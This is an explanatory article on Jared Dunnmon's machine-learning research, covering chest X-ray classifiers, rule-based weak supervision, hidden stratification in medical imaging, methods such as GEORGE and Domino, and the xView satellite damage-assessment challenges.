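# Jared Dunnmon on hidden failures in machine learning and responsible defense AI

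## Dunnmon's career and early work on medical images

Jared Dunnmon is a machine-learning researcher who worked, nearly always with collaborators, on medical imaging at Stanford University and then on artificial intelligence for the Pentagon. Much of the research is about where a model's training labels come from, and whether a good average score hides failures on particular kinds of case, a problem known as hidden stratification. Dunnmon also helped write the 2021 Responsible AI Guidelines at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into US military use, mainly through prototype contracts.

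Dunnmon worked in engineering before turning to medicine. *Jared Dunnmon*, a profile from the Washington think tank CSIS written during Dunnmon's doctoral studies, describes work on X-ray diagnostics and computer models for low-emission burners in gas turbines and aerospace engines. Dunnmon received a doctorate in mechanical engineering from Stanford in 2017, then held an Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Fellowship under the Stanford computer scientist Christopher Ré. Ré's group had developed Snorkel, open-source software that produces training labels from rules. Dunnmon also joined the early team at Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the project.

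Dunnmon was the DIU's technical director for AI from 2020 to 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Jared Dunnmon*, and then vice president of future technologies at the battery firm Our Next Energy. *Jared Dunnmon*, a profile at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists Dunnmon's current job as cofounder and chief scientist of a maritime logistics startup. Dunnmon has kept publishing research alongside these jobs. A publication database's page, *Jared Dunnmon*, lists at least 32 papers between 2017 and 2025, the latest a May 2025 paper on large language models in scientific research.

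### Training and testing an image classifier

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that converts pixels into a score between 0 and 1. For a chest X-ray, the score might stand for the probability that the film shows something abnormal. To train the classifier, a developer feeds it labeled images, and a loss function measures how wrong each score is. The usual loss function for a yes-or-no task is cross-entropy. If an abnormal film gets the score p, the loss is −ln p, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Because nobody programs in a description of a diseased lung, the labels are the only source of that information, which is why Dunnmon gave so much attention in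 his early work to how people make them.

The developer tests the model on images that were not used in training. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a film counts as abnormal. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects at that threshold. If the test set has 100 abnormal films and the model flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms.

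The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if three abnormal films score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two normal films score 0.5 and 0.2, the abnormal film scores higher in five of the six abnormal-normal pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Researchers often call a hundredth of AUC a "point".

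### Chest X-rays, normal or abnormal

Dunnmon was the lead author of *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs*, written with five Stanford colleagues and published in *Radiology* online in November 2018 and in print in 2019. Convolutional networks, the standard design for analyzing images, detect local patterns wherever they occur in the frame. The task was kept deliberately simple, sorting frontal chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The team used 216,431 X-rays from 1998 to 2012, according to Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI*.

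Dunnmon and Ré (2020) explain in *Weak Supervision for Science and Medicine* that the labels for these films came from summary codes doctors had recorded in ordinary practice, rather than from labeling done for the study. Because such codes contain mistakes, the team tested the networks on 533 films with more reliable labels, which two radiologists with 5 and 20 years of training had agreed on. The networks were off-the-shelf designs, and the team shrank every film to 224 by 224 pixels, far below its original resolution, to fit them.

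The AUC was 0.84 with 2,000 training films, 0.95 with 20,000, and 0.96 with 200,000, though the last increase was not statistically significant. An older technique that does not use deep networks reached 0.93. The choice of network design made very little difference, so for this task the number of labeled films, up to about 20,000, mattered more than the model.

The best network alone was slightly less accurate than the radiologists. When the team averaged the network's score with the human rating, the AUC rose to 0.98, significantly better than the network alone. The combination was also more accurate than the human reading alone, evidently because the network and the radiologists made somewhat different mistakes.

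Hospitals could use a network that scores each film on arrival for triage, moving the likely abnormal ones to the front of the queue. This would help most where radiologists are scarce or absent. In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, the team described the hoped-for benefit as "permitting radiologists to spend more time on abnormal studies". However, they tested the networks on stored films and did not measure waiting times or missed diagnoses in a working clinic.

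The finding about 20,000 films matters in practice because many hospitals have archives that large and could train a system on their own patients. But 20,000 films from one hospital will contain few examples of any rare condition, and they reflect that hospital's scanners and reporting habits. Dunnmon's team asked for validation in other patient populations.

### Labels from written reports

The chest study needed little labeling work because the codes already existed. A hospital that wants a detector for bleeding inside the skull may have no such codes, but it will usually have a written report for each scan. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to turn those reports into training labels. The approach is a form of weak supervision, which means training a model on many imperfect labels produced by rules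 instead of labels experts make one by one. It is "cross-modal" because the rules work on text while the finished model works on images or signals.

Dunnmon and Alexander Ratner contributed equally as lead authors. According to the paper's preprint (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019), Dunnmon helped conceive the study, design and run the experiments, write the code, and tune the rules, and he prepared the manuscript with Ratner.

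A clinician first writes rules, called labeling functions. Each is a few lines of Python that label a report "abnormal" or "normal", or abstain. One returns "abnormal" whenever the report contains a word beginning with "pneumo". Others look up terms in a medical vocabulary or use the report's length, since short reports tend to describe normal cases. The clinician checks the rules against a development set of about 200 labeled reports, which are not used as training data, and revises them.

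The rules often contradict one another, so a statistical component called the label model estimates how accurate each rule is from the pattern of agreements and conflicts alone.

A small invented example shows how this is possible. Rule A returns "abnormal" if the report recommends a follow-up scan. Rule B returns "abnormal" if a word beginning with "pneumo" appears without a "no" before it, and Rule C if the report runs past fifty words. Otherwise each returns "normal". Over thousands of reports, A agrees with B 68% of the time and with C 68% of the time, while B and C agree only 58% of the time. Assume that the rules make their errors independently, and equally often on normal and abnormal reports. Write a rule's edge over guessing as e = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect rule an edge of 1. For any two rules, the product of their edges then equals 2 ×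 (agreement rate) − 1:

e_A · e_B = 0.36  e_A · e_C = 0.36  e_B · e_C = 0.16

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives e_A² = 0.81. So e_A is 0.9, and e_B and e_C are both 0.4. Rule A is therefore right 95% of the time and the other two 70% of the time, and the calculation uses no true labels. The equations also hold if every edge is negative, but the method excludes that solution by assuming that most of the rules do better than chance.

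A short report might read, "No pneumothorax. New nodule in right upper lobe. Recommend follow-up CT." Rule A returns "abnormal" and rules B and C return "normal", so a simple majority vote would label the scan normal. If half of all reports are abnormal, the weighted odds of "abnormal" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70) × (0.30/0.70), or about 3.5 to 1, which gives the scan a label of 0.78.

The real label model estimates the accuracies of all the rules at once, including those that abstain, by finding the values that make the observed table of answers most probable. The independence assumption can fail because two rules keyed to the same phrase will agree whether or not they are right, which can make them look more accurate than they are. The preprint's version therefore also estimated which rules depend on each other.

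The rules leave some reports unlabeled. To label these, the team added a text network in the 2020 paper that learns to reproduce the label model's output from the raw words of a report. They used it only for tasks where the label model covered less than 90% of the development set or had an AUC below 0.90 on that set, which were the two X-ray tasks.

Finally, the image model trains on the scans and their probabilistic labels. For the report above, the loss is 0.78 times the loss for "abnormal" plus 0.22 times the loss for "normal", so an uncertain label affects the model's weights less than a confident one. The finished model takes only the image as input, because a new scan doesn't have a report yet. In theory, the bound on the model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of unlabeled scans grows, the same rate as with hand labels, so four times as many scans would halve the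 bound with no more work from the clinician.

### Results on four tasks

Dunnmon and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, knee X-rays, CT scans of the head, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For each task, they trained the same network design separately on the labels generated by rules, on a large hand-labeled set, and on a random tenth of that hand-labeled set.

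| Task | Rules written | Large hand-labeled set | Model trained on rule-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: normal or abnormal | 20 | 50,000 images | No significant difference from the large set |
| Knee X-ray: normal or abnormal | 18 | 30,000 images | Several AUC points above the large set |
| Head CT: bleeding or none | 7 | 4,000 scans | No significant difference from the large set |
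| EEG: seizure onset or none | 11 | 30,000 signals | Below the large set; no significant difference from the tenth |

On average, the rule-trained models came within 1.75 AUC points of those trained on the large sets and beat those trained on the tenths by 10.25 points. The head CT result deserves some caution because each test included only about 20 scans with bleeding. Of the 340 scans with a consensus label, 39 showed bleeding, and half of the 340 were used for testing. A test that small can easily miss a real difference between two models. The team repeated the split five times to steady the estimate, but this added no new cases.

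The paper also compares the full method with a plain majority vote of the rules, and the gains vary by task. On chest X-rays, the text network added about 4 points, almost regardless of whether it had learned from the label model or the majority vote. On knee X-rays, the label model's weighting added 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the text network added 4 more. On head CT and EEG, a majority vote did about as well as any other method, because doctors tend to describe hemorrhages and seizures in consistent terms. The full method improves on a majority vote mainly in broad screening tasks, where a report may mention any of many findings.

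Writing the rules took less than eight hours of clinician time per task. Dunnmon and colleagues estimated that the method reached statistically equivalent performance with 96% less labeling time than hand labeling. They estimated the hand-labeling time by multiplying the number of scans by typical reading times from the literature. At 1 minute 38 seconds per film, 50,000 chest X-rays would take about 1,360 hours.

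The "hand labels" also varied in how they were made. Radiologists had assigned the chest film labels while reading the films for ordinary care, and one person had assigned the head CT labels by reading each report. The EEG labels were technicians' marks of possible seizures, which Dunnmon and Ré elsewhere treat as a form of weak supervision. So the rules were compared with labels that had errors of their own, and for the chest films, Stanford had already done the labeling that the rules would save. The saving is more convincing for a hospital starting a new task from nothing, where the choice is between a day of writing rules and months of reading scans. Developers now also use large language models to label scans directly from the text of the reports. This removes most of the rule-writing, though someone still has to check how often the labels are wrong.

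All the data came from one hospital, and the method needs a written report to work from. Like the *Radiology* study, this work is also limited by having only one coarse label for each scan and one average score for each task. "Abnormal" on a chest film covers everything from a broken rib to a collapsed lung, and the AUC combines them all. If a model fails on one uncommon condition, the AUC barely changes because few of the pairs used to calculate it involve that condition. The 533 test films may include only a handful of such cases, or none. Dunnmon and colleagues list "failures on critical subsets" among the problems that quick retraining might address, and in March 2020 Dunnmon and Ré named hidden stratification as a subject for future work.

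## Good average scores that hide failures on subgroups

Hidden stratification occurs when a labeled class (the superclass) contains unlabeled subclasses on which a model may perform very differently. For example, "collapsed lung, not yet treated" is a subclass of "collapsed lung". Dunnmon's own models for classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal had this problem. They did substantially worse on fractures than on other diseases, as Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) note in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

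A high average can hide a failure on a small subgroup. Suppose that 100 patients in a test set have a disease, 90 of them easy cases and 10 hard ones, and that a model detects 98% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones. Its overall sensitivity is 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 60% = 94.2%. If it missed every hard case, its overall sensitivity would still be 88.2%. A new version that detected 99% of the easy cases but only 51% of the hard ones would also score 94.2%, so comparing the overall figures would not reveal the change.

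Dunnmon and Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide, share first authorship of the hidden stratification paper, which they wrote with Gustavo Carneiro and Christopher Ré. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) released an earlier, shorter version under the same title. Both versions contain the main X-ray results, and the 2020 conference paper adds tests on everyday photographs and more statistics.

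### Three ways to look for failing subclasses

The paper compares three methods that a developer applies to the test set. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label them. This allows professional bodies to agree on definitions, but it misses any subclass that nobody thought of. Labeling every subclass is also slow or impossible, and a new treatment that looks different on a scan can make the list outdated.

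In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. The auditor doesn't need a list of subclasses and can find patterns no one expected. However, the method depends on what one person notices, and a rare but dangerous subclass may hardly appear among the images the auditor reviews.

The last method, algorithmic measurement, usually means clustering. An algorithm groups the test images by the model's features, which are the numbers its last layers compute from each image, and the developer compares error rates between groups. This saves expert time, but it works only if those features separate the subclass from other images. Someone also still has to look at the images to see what a group has in common.

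### What makes a subclass fail

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's team expected four conditions to make a model perform poorly on a subclass: few training examples, unreliable labels, subtle visual signs, and a spurious correlate. A spurious correlate is a feature that is correlated with the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. A model that relies on one tends to fail on cases that lack it.

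For the 2020 paper, the team tested the effects of rarity and bad labels on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs with 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. They trained a network on the superclass labels alone. In some superclasses, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 points below the superclass average. When they shuffled the subclass labels at random, the variation between subclasses shrank by 66% on average, so chance could not explain most of that variation. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphin photographs from training, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by only 4 points. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain photographs cut accuracy on mountains from 90% to 73%.

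The hip fracture results, which are in both versions, show how rarity and subtle signs affect a very accurate model. The model had an AUC of 0.994, and its sensitivity was 0.981 overall but 0.900 for subtle fractures and 0.911 for cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so a sensitivity of 0.900 means the model missed about four of them. Those were about a third of all the fractures it missed, although subtle fractures made up only 6% of the cases. In the 2020 paper, the AUCs for these subclasses did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, but the sensitivities at the working threshold did. A developer who reported only AUCs by subclass could therefore have missed the problem.

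Rarity alone is a poor guide to where a model will fail. MURA is a public set of bone and joint X-rays labeled normal or abnormal, and in both versions the model's overall AUC on it was 0.91. The AUC was 0.98 for films showing metal implants, which made up only 11% of the abnormal class but are very bright on X-ray. It was 0.76 for films showing degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of that class. The signs of the disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's team did not think this failure would matter much clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

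The collapsed lung result is far more serious. Oakden-Rayner reviewed the errors of a widely copied chest X-ray model and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Oakden-Rayner then labeled the collapsed-lung cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible. Both versions of the paper report an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so the good overall score came largely from patients whom doctors had already treated. A detector is needed for the untreated cases, which can be fatal. In the 2020 paper, even at a threshold where half of the films without a collapsed lung raised a false alarm, the model missed 15% of the untreated cases, compared with 1% of the treated ones.

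The team then checked whether simple clustering could have found these subclasses without a radiologist. It largely did for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 84% of the films in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Both versions include these figures.

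Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon made recommendations for regulators in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a blog article for a wider audience. They imagined an aggressive subtype that makes up 5% of cancers. A detector with 95% sensitivity could miss every one of those cases and still match doctors on average. Since nobody can test every subclass, they proposed testing "subsets of concern", which are medically dangerous and on which the model is likely to perform poorly. Professional bodies would list these subsets for each task. For a collapsed lung detector, for example, results on patients without drains would have to be reported. They also wanted hospitals to keep auditing errors after deployment, because the lists will always miss some subclasses.

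### GEORGE: training for the worst group

*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) proposed GEORGE, a method that tries both to find weak subclasses and to repair the model without any subclass labels. Nimit Sohoni was the first of the paper's five authors and Dunnmon was the second.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all n training examples:

R(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its superclass label, and ℓ the loss. Worst-group training instead takes the average loss within each subclass c, which has n_c examples, and minimizes the largest of these averages:

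R_worst(f) = max over c of [ (1/n_c) · Σ_{i in c} ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.05 on 90 easy cases and 0.90 on 10 hard ones. Ordinary training minimizes the average over all 100 cases, which is 0.135, so each hard case has a weight of 1/100. Worst-group training minimizes the larger of the two group averages, which is 0.90, so each hard case has a weight of 1/10 and the easy cases have no weight until their average loss becomes the larger one.

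Sohoni and colleagues give a simple case in which ordinary training fails on rare groups and worst-group training succeeds. Each example has two coordinates, and the model predicts "positive" if a weighted sum of them is above zero. Most positives lie near (4, 4) and a few near (−4, 2). Most negatives lie near (−4, −4) and a few near (4, −2). As the rare groups shrink, ordinary training settles on the score x₁ + x₂. This gives the common positives 8 but the rare positives −2, so the model gets nearly all the rare ones wrong. Worst-group training settles on a multiple of −x₁ + 4x₂, which gives both positive groups 12 and both negative groups −12. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution because the rare examples add so little to the average loss.

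This objective requires subclass labels, which are missing in hidden stratification, so GEORGE estimates them. The developer trains a model in the ordinary way, extracts its features for every training image, and uses them to cluster the images within each superclass. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters using a standard measure of how compact and well separated they are. Because the clusters that matter are often small, it also splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that is better defined than its parent. Finally, the developer trains a new model to minimize the loss on the worst cluster. The process takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

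A model computes its answer from its features, so if two subclasses had identical features, the model would have the same error rate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the subclasses are at least partly separable in the features, though it does not guarantee that a clustering algorithm will separate the images by subclass.

### How well GEORGE worked

The team tested GEORGE on four image collections. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95% of them on the matching background, so a model can learn to judge by the background. The team removed 95% of the eights from a set of handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. CelebA contains celebrity faces labeled blond or not blond, and only 6% of the blond faces are men's. ISIC contains images of skin lesions labeled benign or malignant, and 48% of the benign images include a brightly colored patch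 that has nothing to do with the lesion.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. For skin lesions, it instead gives the AUC on the harder benign cases, those that needed a biopsy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Training with true subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | about 91% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
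| Celebrity faces | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

On average, GEORGE cut the worst-group error rate by 22%, and training with the true labels cut it by 51%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, on Waterbirds from 97.3% to 95.7%. The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 22 percentage points", which is more than any gain in the table. The team got that figure on Waterbirds by choosing the final model with a validation set in which the rare groups were more common than in training. They used no subclass labels to make the choice, but someone had to have collected the more balanced set.

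On the face dataset, clustering failed to isolate the blond men. The cluster that best matched them contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its members. For this dataset, the algorithm clustered the images by a single number, roughly how far each one lay toward the wrong side of the model's decision boundary, so it mostly separated hard images from easy ones. When the team instead clustered features from a network pretrained on a huge general image collection, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the same features gave worse results on the other three datasets and scored poorly on the automatic quality measure even for the faces, so a developer without some subclass labels would not have known to use them.

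Clustering can also overestimate a model's worst-group accuracy. On the face images, the ordinary model scored 56.7% on its worst cluster but only 40.3% on its true worst group. The cluster estimate was still much closer to the true figure than the overall accuracy of 95.7%.

On the skin lesions, GEORGE helped find the model's weakness but did not fix it. The overall AUC was 0.957, but the clusters showed that the patches made many benign images very easy to classify. Without those images the AUC was 0.922, and on the biopsy cases it was 0.875. Retraining did not help, even with the true patch labels, so the cases were probably harder to classify. A hospital could still set a different threshold for the difficult group.

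Worst-group training also works badly with wrong labels, because a cluster of mislabeled images has a high loss and training focuses on it. In the team's tests, GEORGE worked despite label errors only while a superclass had fewer mislabeled images than its smallest subclass had members. This limit matters for medical models trained on labels generated by rules from written reports, as in Dunnmon's earlier work. If a rare condition makes up 3% of a class and the rules get 5% of the labels wrong, GEORGE could easily treat the errors as a subclass.

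### Domino: describing the failures in words

With GEORGE, a person still has to look at each cluster and guess what its images share. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated this step. Dunnmon helped conceive the study and design the experiments, while others wrote the code. Domino uses a network trained on paired images and text, which places a picture and a matching phrase close together in the same space. It groups images with similar appearances, true labels and model predictions, then picks the phrase closest to each group. On photographs, features from this kind of general-purpose network worked much better than the classifier's own, except where a spurious correlate caused the errors. In 1,235 test settings where the failing group was known, Domino found it in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first choice of phrase named the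 group correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the cause of the failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security".

### Whether the discovered groups matter clinically

Domino was tested on cases where the researchers already knew which subgroups the model failed on, which a hospital would not know. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a simplified version of Domino to chest X-rays and skin lesion images. They compared the results with the usual breakdown by recorded details such as age and sex. On the chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups were around 90%. The usual breakdown found no group that weak. The discovered groups did not match sex, age or ethnicity, though on the skin images they matched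 visible traits such as lesion color and size.

Some of these gaps are hard to interpret. The model's accuracy on one group of 738 skin lesions was only 5%, but just 17 were malignant. The method groups images partly by the model's own output, so it can put the lesions that the model flagged as cancer together. Where cancer is rare, most flagged lesions are benign even if the model is good. Bissoto and colleagues provide more convincing evidence with an experiment in which they added an artificial hospital tag to X-rays. They gave the algorithm no information about the tag, and it found groups whose accuracy matched the true accuracy on images with and without the tag.

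More recent work suggests that many discovered groups reflect how the X-ray was taken. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared 15 discovered groups of chest X-rays with detailed records and found that acquisition factors had the strongest links to the groups. Sex had a mild influence on five groups, and only three of 12 other medical conditions had a significant link to any. Some differences between the groups remained unexplained, because the study could test only what the hospital had recorded. A group defined by imaging technique can still matter to patients, because staff often X-ray the sickest people in bed with portable machines. But it is a different kind of finding from "untreated collapsed lung", and a doctor has to decide whether it is dangerous.

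Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, doubt that a model's features are the right place to look for failing subgroups. Training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation such as noise and sharpness, so its features may no longer contain whatever causes the errors. They instead grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each image contains. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and class mix, at times nearly twice as much. This is compatible with the argument that a failing subclass must be partly separable in the features, because the difference there can be too small for clustering to detect. The drawback is that a radiologist can learn very little about which patients are at risk from an unusual mix of fine and coarse detail.

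Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, took the opposite approach and started from categories that people can name, such as age, camera type and image quality. Their method, CAPRA, predicts these categories from the image and corrects the predictions with a small set of labeled cases. They added it to five existing training methods on three medical datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The highest worst-group accuracy on eye images was 79.0%, from a training method that had scored 66.9% without CAPRA. In the remaining combination, on chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and average performance fell by 8.5 points.

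Because CAPRA relies on named categories, it has the same weakness as schema completion. It cannot look for a category that nobody listed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that minimizing the worst loss over known groups does not directly control the loss on a group left out.

When experts have labeled the subgroups, researchers can also check whether poor performance on one is explained by its overlap with another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography study, found that models were more likely to miss abnormalities that showed architectural distortion, a subtle pulling of the breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Clustering the missed cases would not have separated these factors.

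*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the field's recurring failures and calls for reporting sensitivity by subgroup, with confidence intervals. Those intervals can be very wide. If a model detects 6 of 10 hard cases, the 95% interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to 55–65% takes about 370 hard cases. If one in ten patients with the disease is a hard case, a random sample would need about 3,700 patients with the disease to include that many. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommended collecting hard cases deliberately instead.

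## The xView challenges on building damage and illegal fishing

Analysts still do much of the work of reading satellite images by eye, which is slow when a disaster covers a whole region. The Defense Innovation Unit's xView challenges are open prize competitions to automate parts of this work. The unit's *xView Challenge Series* describes them as a way to benchmark algorithms and attract new ideas. Government agencies and nonprofits can use the open-source winning entries for free, and prizewinners become eligible for follow-on agreements with the Pentagon. The first challenge, in 2018, was to find 60 kinds of object in overhead images. xView2 covered building damage in 2019, and xView3 covered ships in 2021.

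Entrants receive labeled images for training and submit predictions for other images whose labels the organizers keep secret. In xView2, each example is a pair of images of the same place, before and after a disaster. Entrants return one map showing which pixels are buildings and another giving each building pixel a damage grade. In xView3, each example is a radar image, and entrants return a list of objects with the position, type and estimated length of each.

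Dunnmon did not create xView2, which opened before he joined the DIU. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), the paper on its dataset, has nine authors from Carnegie Mellon University, the DIU and the company CrowdAI, and Dunnmon is not one of them. He later presented the challenge's results as the DIU's technical director. He had a larger part in xView3, which ran while he held that job, and is the last of eight authors on its dataset paper, *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Fernando Paolo, Tsu-ting Tim Lin and Ritwik Gupta contributed equally as lead authors. Gupta, also the first author of *xBD*, was the main link between the two projects.

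### How xView2 graded damage

The xBD dataset covers 19 disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, floods, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. It has 22,068 images, in 11,034 pairs, and 850,736 building outlines. The number of buildings is about 425,000, because the damage grade counts in the paper add up to exactly half the number of outlines, evidently because each building is outlined in both images of a pair. The number of outlines is often mistakenly given as the number of buildings.

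Annotators outlined the buildings on the image taken before the disaster, since a disaster can change or erase a building's shape. The team then laid the outlines over the image taken afterward. Several annotators then graded each building as undamaged, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. After a round of review, experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency checked random samples. They found that 2–3% of the grades were wrong and corrected them.

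The middle grades are hard to tell apart, partly because of how the scale defines them. A flooded building has minor damage if there is "water surrounding structure" and major damage if it is "surrounded by water/mud". *xFBD* (Melamed, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) also shows neighboring buildings that have different grades but no visible difference between their roofs.

About three-quarters of the buildings are undamaged, so a model that graded everything "no damage" would be about 75% accurate. The challenge used F1 scores instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct. Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, give the full rule:

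score = 0.3 × F1(buildings) + 0.7 × F1(damage)

F1(damage) = 4 / (1/F1(none) + 1/F1(minor) + 1/F1(major) + 1/F1(destroyed))

The second line is the harmonic mean of the scores for the four grades, which is low if any one score is low, so an entrant could not win by ignoring a rare grade. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

| Damage grade | Buildings | Baseline F1 | Winner F1 |
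|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313,033 | 0.663 | 0.929 |
| Minor | 36,860 | 0.144 | 0.615 |
| Major | 29,904 | 0.009 | 0.778 |
| Destroyed | 31,560 | 0.466 | 0.872 |

The organizers' simple baseline model scored 0.265 overall and detected under 1% of the major damage. Victor Durnov's winning entry, which combined twelve networks, scored 0.804 when Gerard and colleagues ran it on the test set. At an event covered in GovCIO Media's *AI Partnerships Are Improving Defense Health, Business, Disaster Aid*, Dunnmon said the top three entries had an 80% success rate at detecting damage and the best one was 266% better than the baseline. The 80% is probably the 0.80 score, which does not measure the share of damaged buildings that a model finds. The winner's score was about three times the baseline's, an improvement of roughly 200% rather than 266%.

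### Use in real disasters

Agencies used the winning models after the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, the 2020 California wildfires and several hurricanes, according to the Defense Innovation Unit. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, the models supported several search and rescue teams on the ground and helped identify damage that nobody had reported, according to the Risk and Resilience Hub. Neither account includes measurements of time saved or survivors found.

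An *MIT Technology Review* article on the Turkish deployment, which the disaster-information service IKCEST summarized, put the model's accuracy at up to 85 or 90%. It also reported that the model largely misses damage to the sides of buildings, because satellite images are taken from above. Gupta told the magazine that first responders were reluctant to trust damage assessments made from space.

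### What the xView2 score leaves unknown

The xView2 test images come from the same disasters as the training images, often from nearby streets. The score therefore measures how well a model maps the rest of a disaster it has partly seen, but responders need maps of new disasters.

Gerard and colleagues rearranged the data so that no test disaster appeared in training, then retrained one of the winner's networks and a simpler model of their own. Both were only a few points worse at locating buildings and at recognizing undamaged and destroyed ones. But the score for minor damage fell by roughly 20% and for major damage by roughly half. Part of the reason may be that the mix of damage grades varies greatly between disasters. Wildfires mostly leave buildings either untouched or destroyed, while more than half of the building area in the Hurricane Matthew images has minor damage.

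A model can also score well by relying on the surrounding neighborhood instead of the building itself, since damaged buildings tend to be close together. Melamed and colleagues tested this by blending a single damaged building into an image of an undamaged area. On these images, the top five xView2 entries had F1 scores of 0.07 to 0.11 for destroyed buildings. Isolated damage is a case of hidden stratification, and the harmonic mean doesn't reveal the failure because the four damage grades don't separate isolated damage from other damage.

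In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in both directions on nine models, including the xView2 winner. On real isolated cases in the xBD test set, the winner missed 40% of the damaged buildings. The team then cut buildings out of one scene and pasted them into another without changing their pixels. The winner detected only 20% of the damaged buildings pasted among intact ones, and it misclassified as damaged 87% of the intact buildings pasted among heavily damaged ones. The team left floods out of this comparison because the damage scale defines flood damage by the surrounding water.

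They also tested the winning model on İslahiye, a Turkish town that the 2023 earthquakes damaged heavily. Its average F1 across grades was 0.467, compared with 0.822 on the xBD test set, even though the İslahiye test had three grades instead of four. It correctly graded 22 of the 72 destroyed buildings. This is compatible with the 85–90% accuracy reported from the field, because 93% of the buildings in the İslahiye test were intact, so a model that found no damage would be 93% accurate. Isolated damage was also more common there, with 43% of the damaged buildings standing among intact neighbors, compared with 10% in xBD outside floods.

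Guo and colleagues partly fixed the problem by combining the winner's prediction with those of two new models. One takes only the building as input, and the other trains on images with swapped surroundings. In İslahiye, this raised the share of destroyed buildings graded correctly from 31% to 42%.

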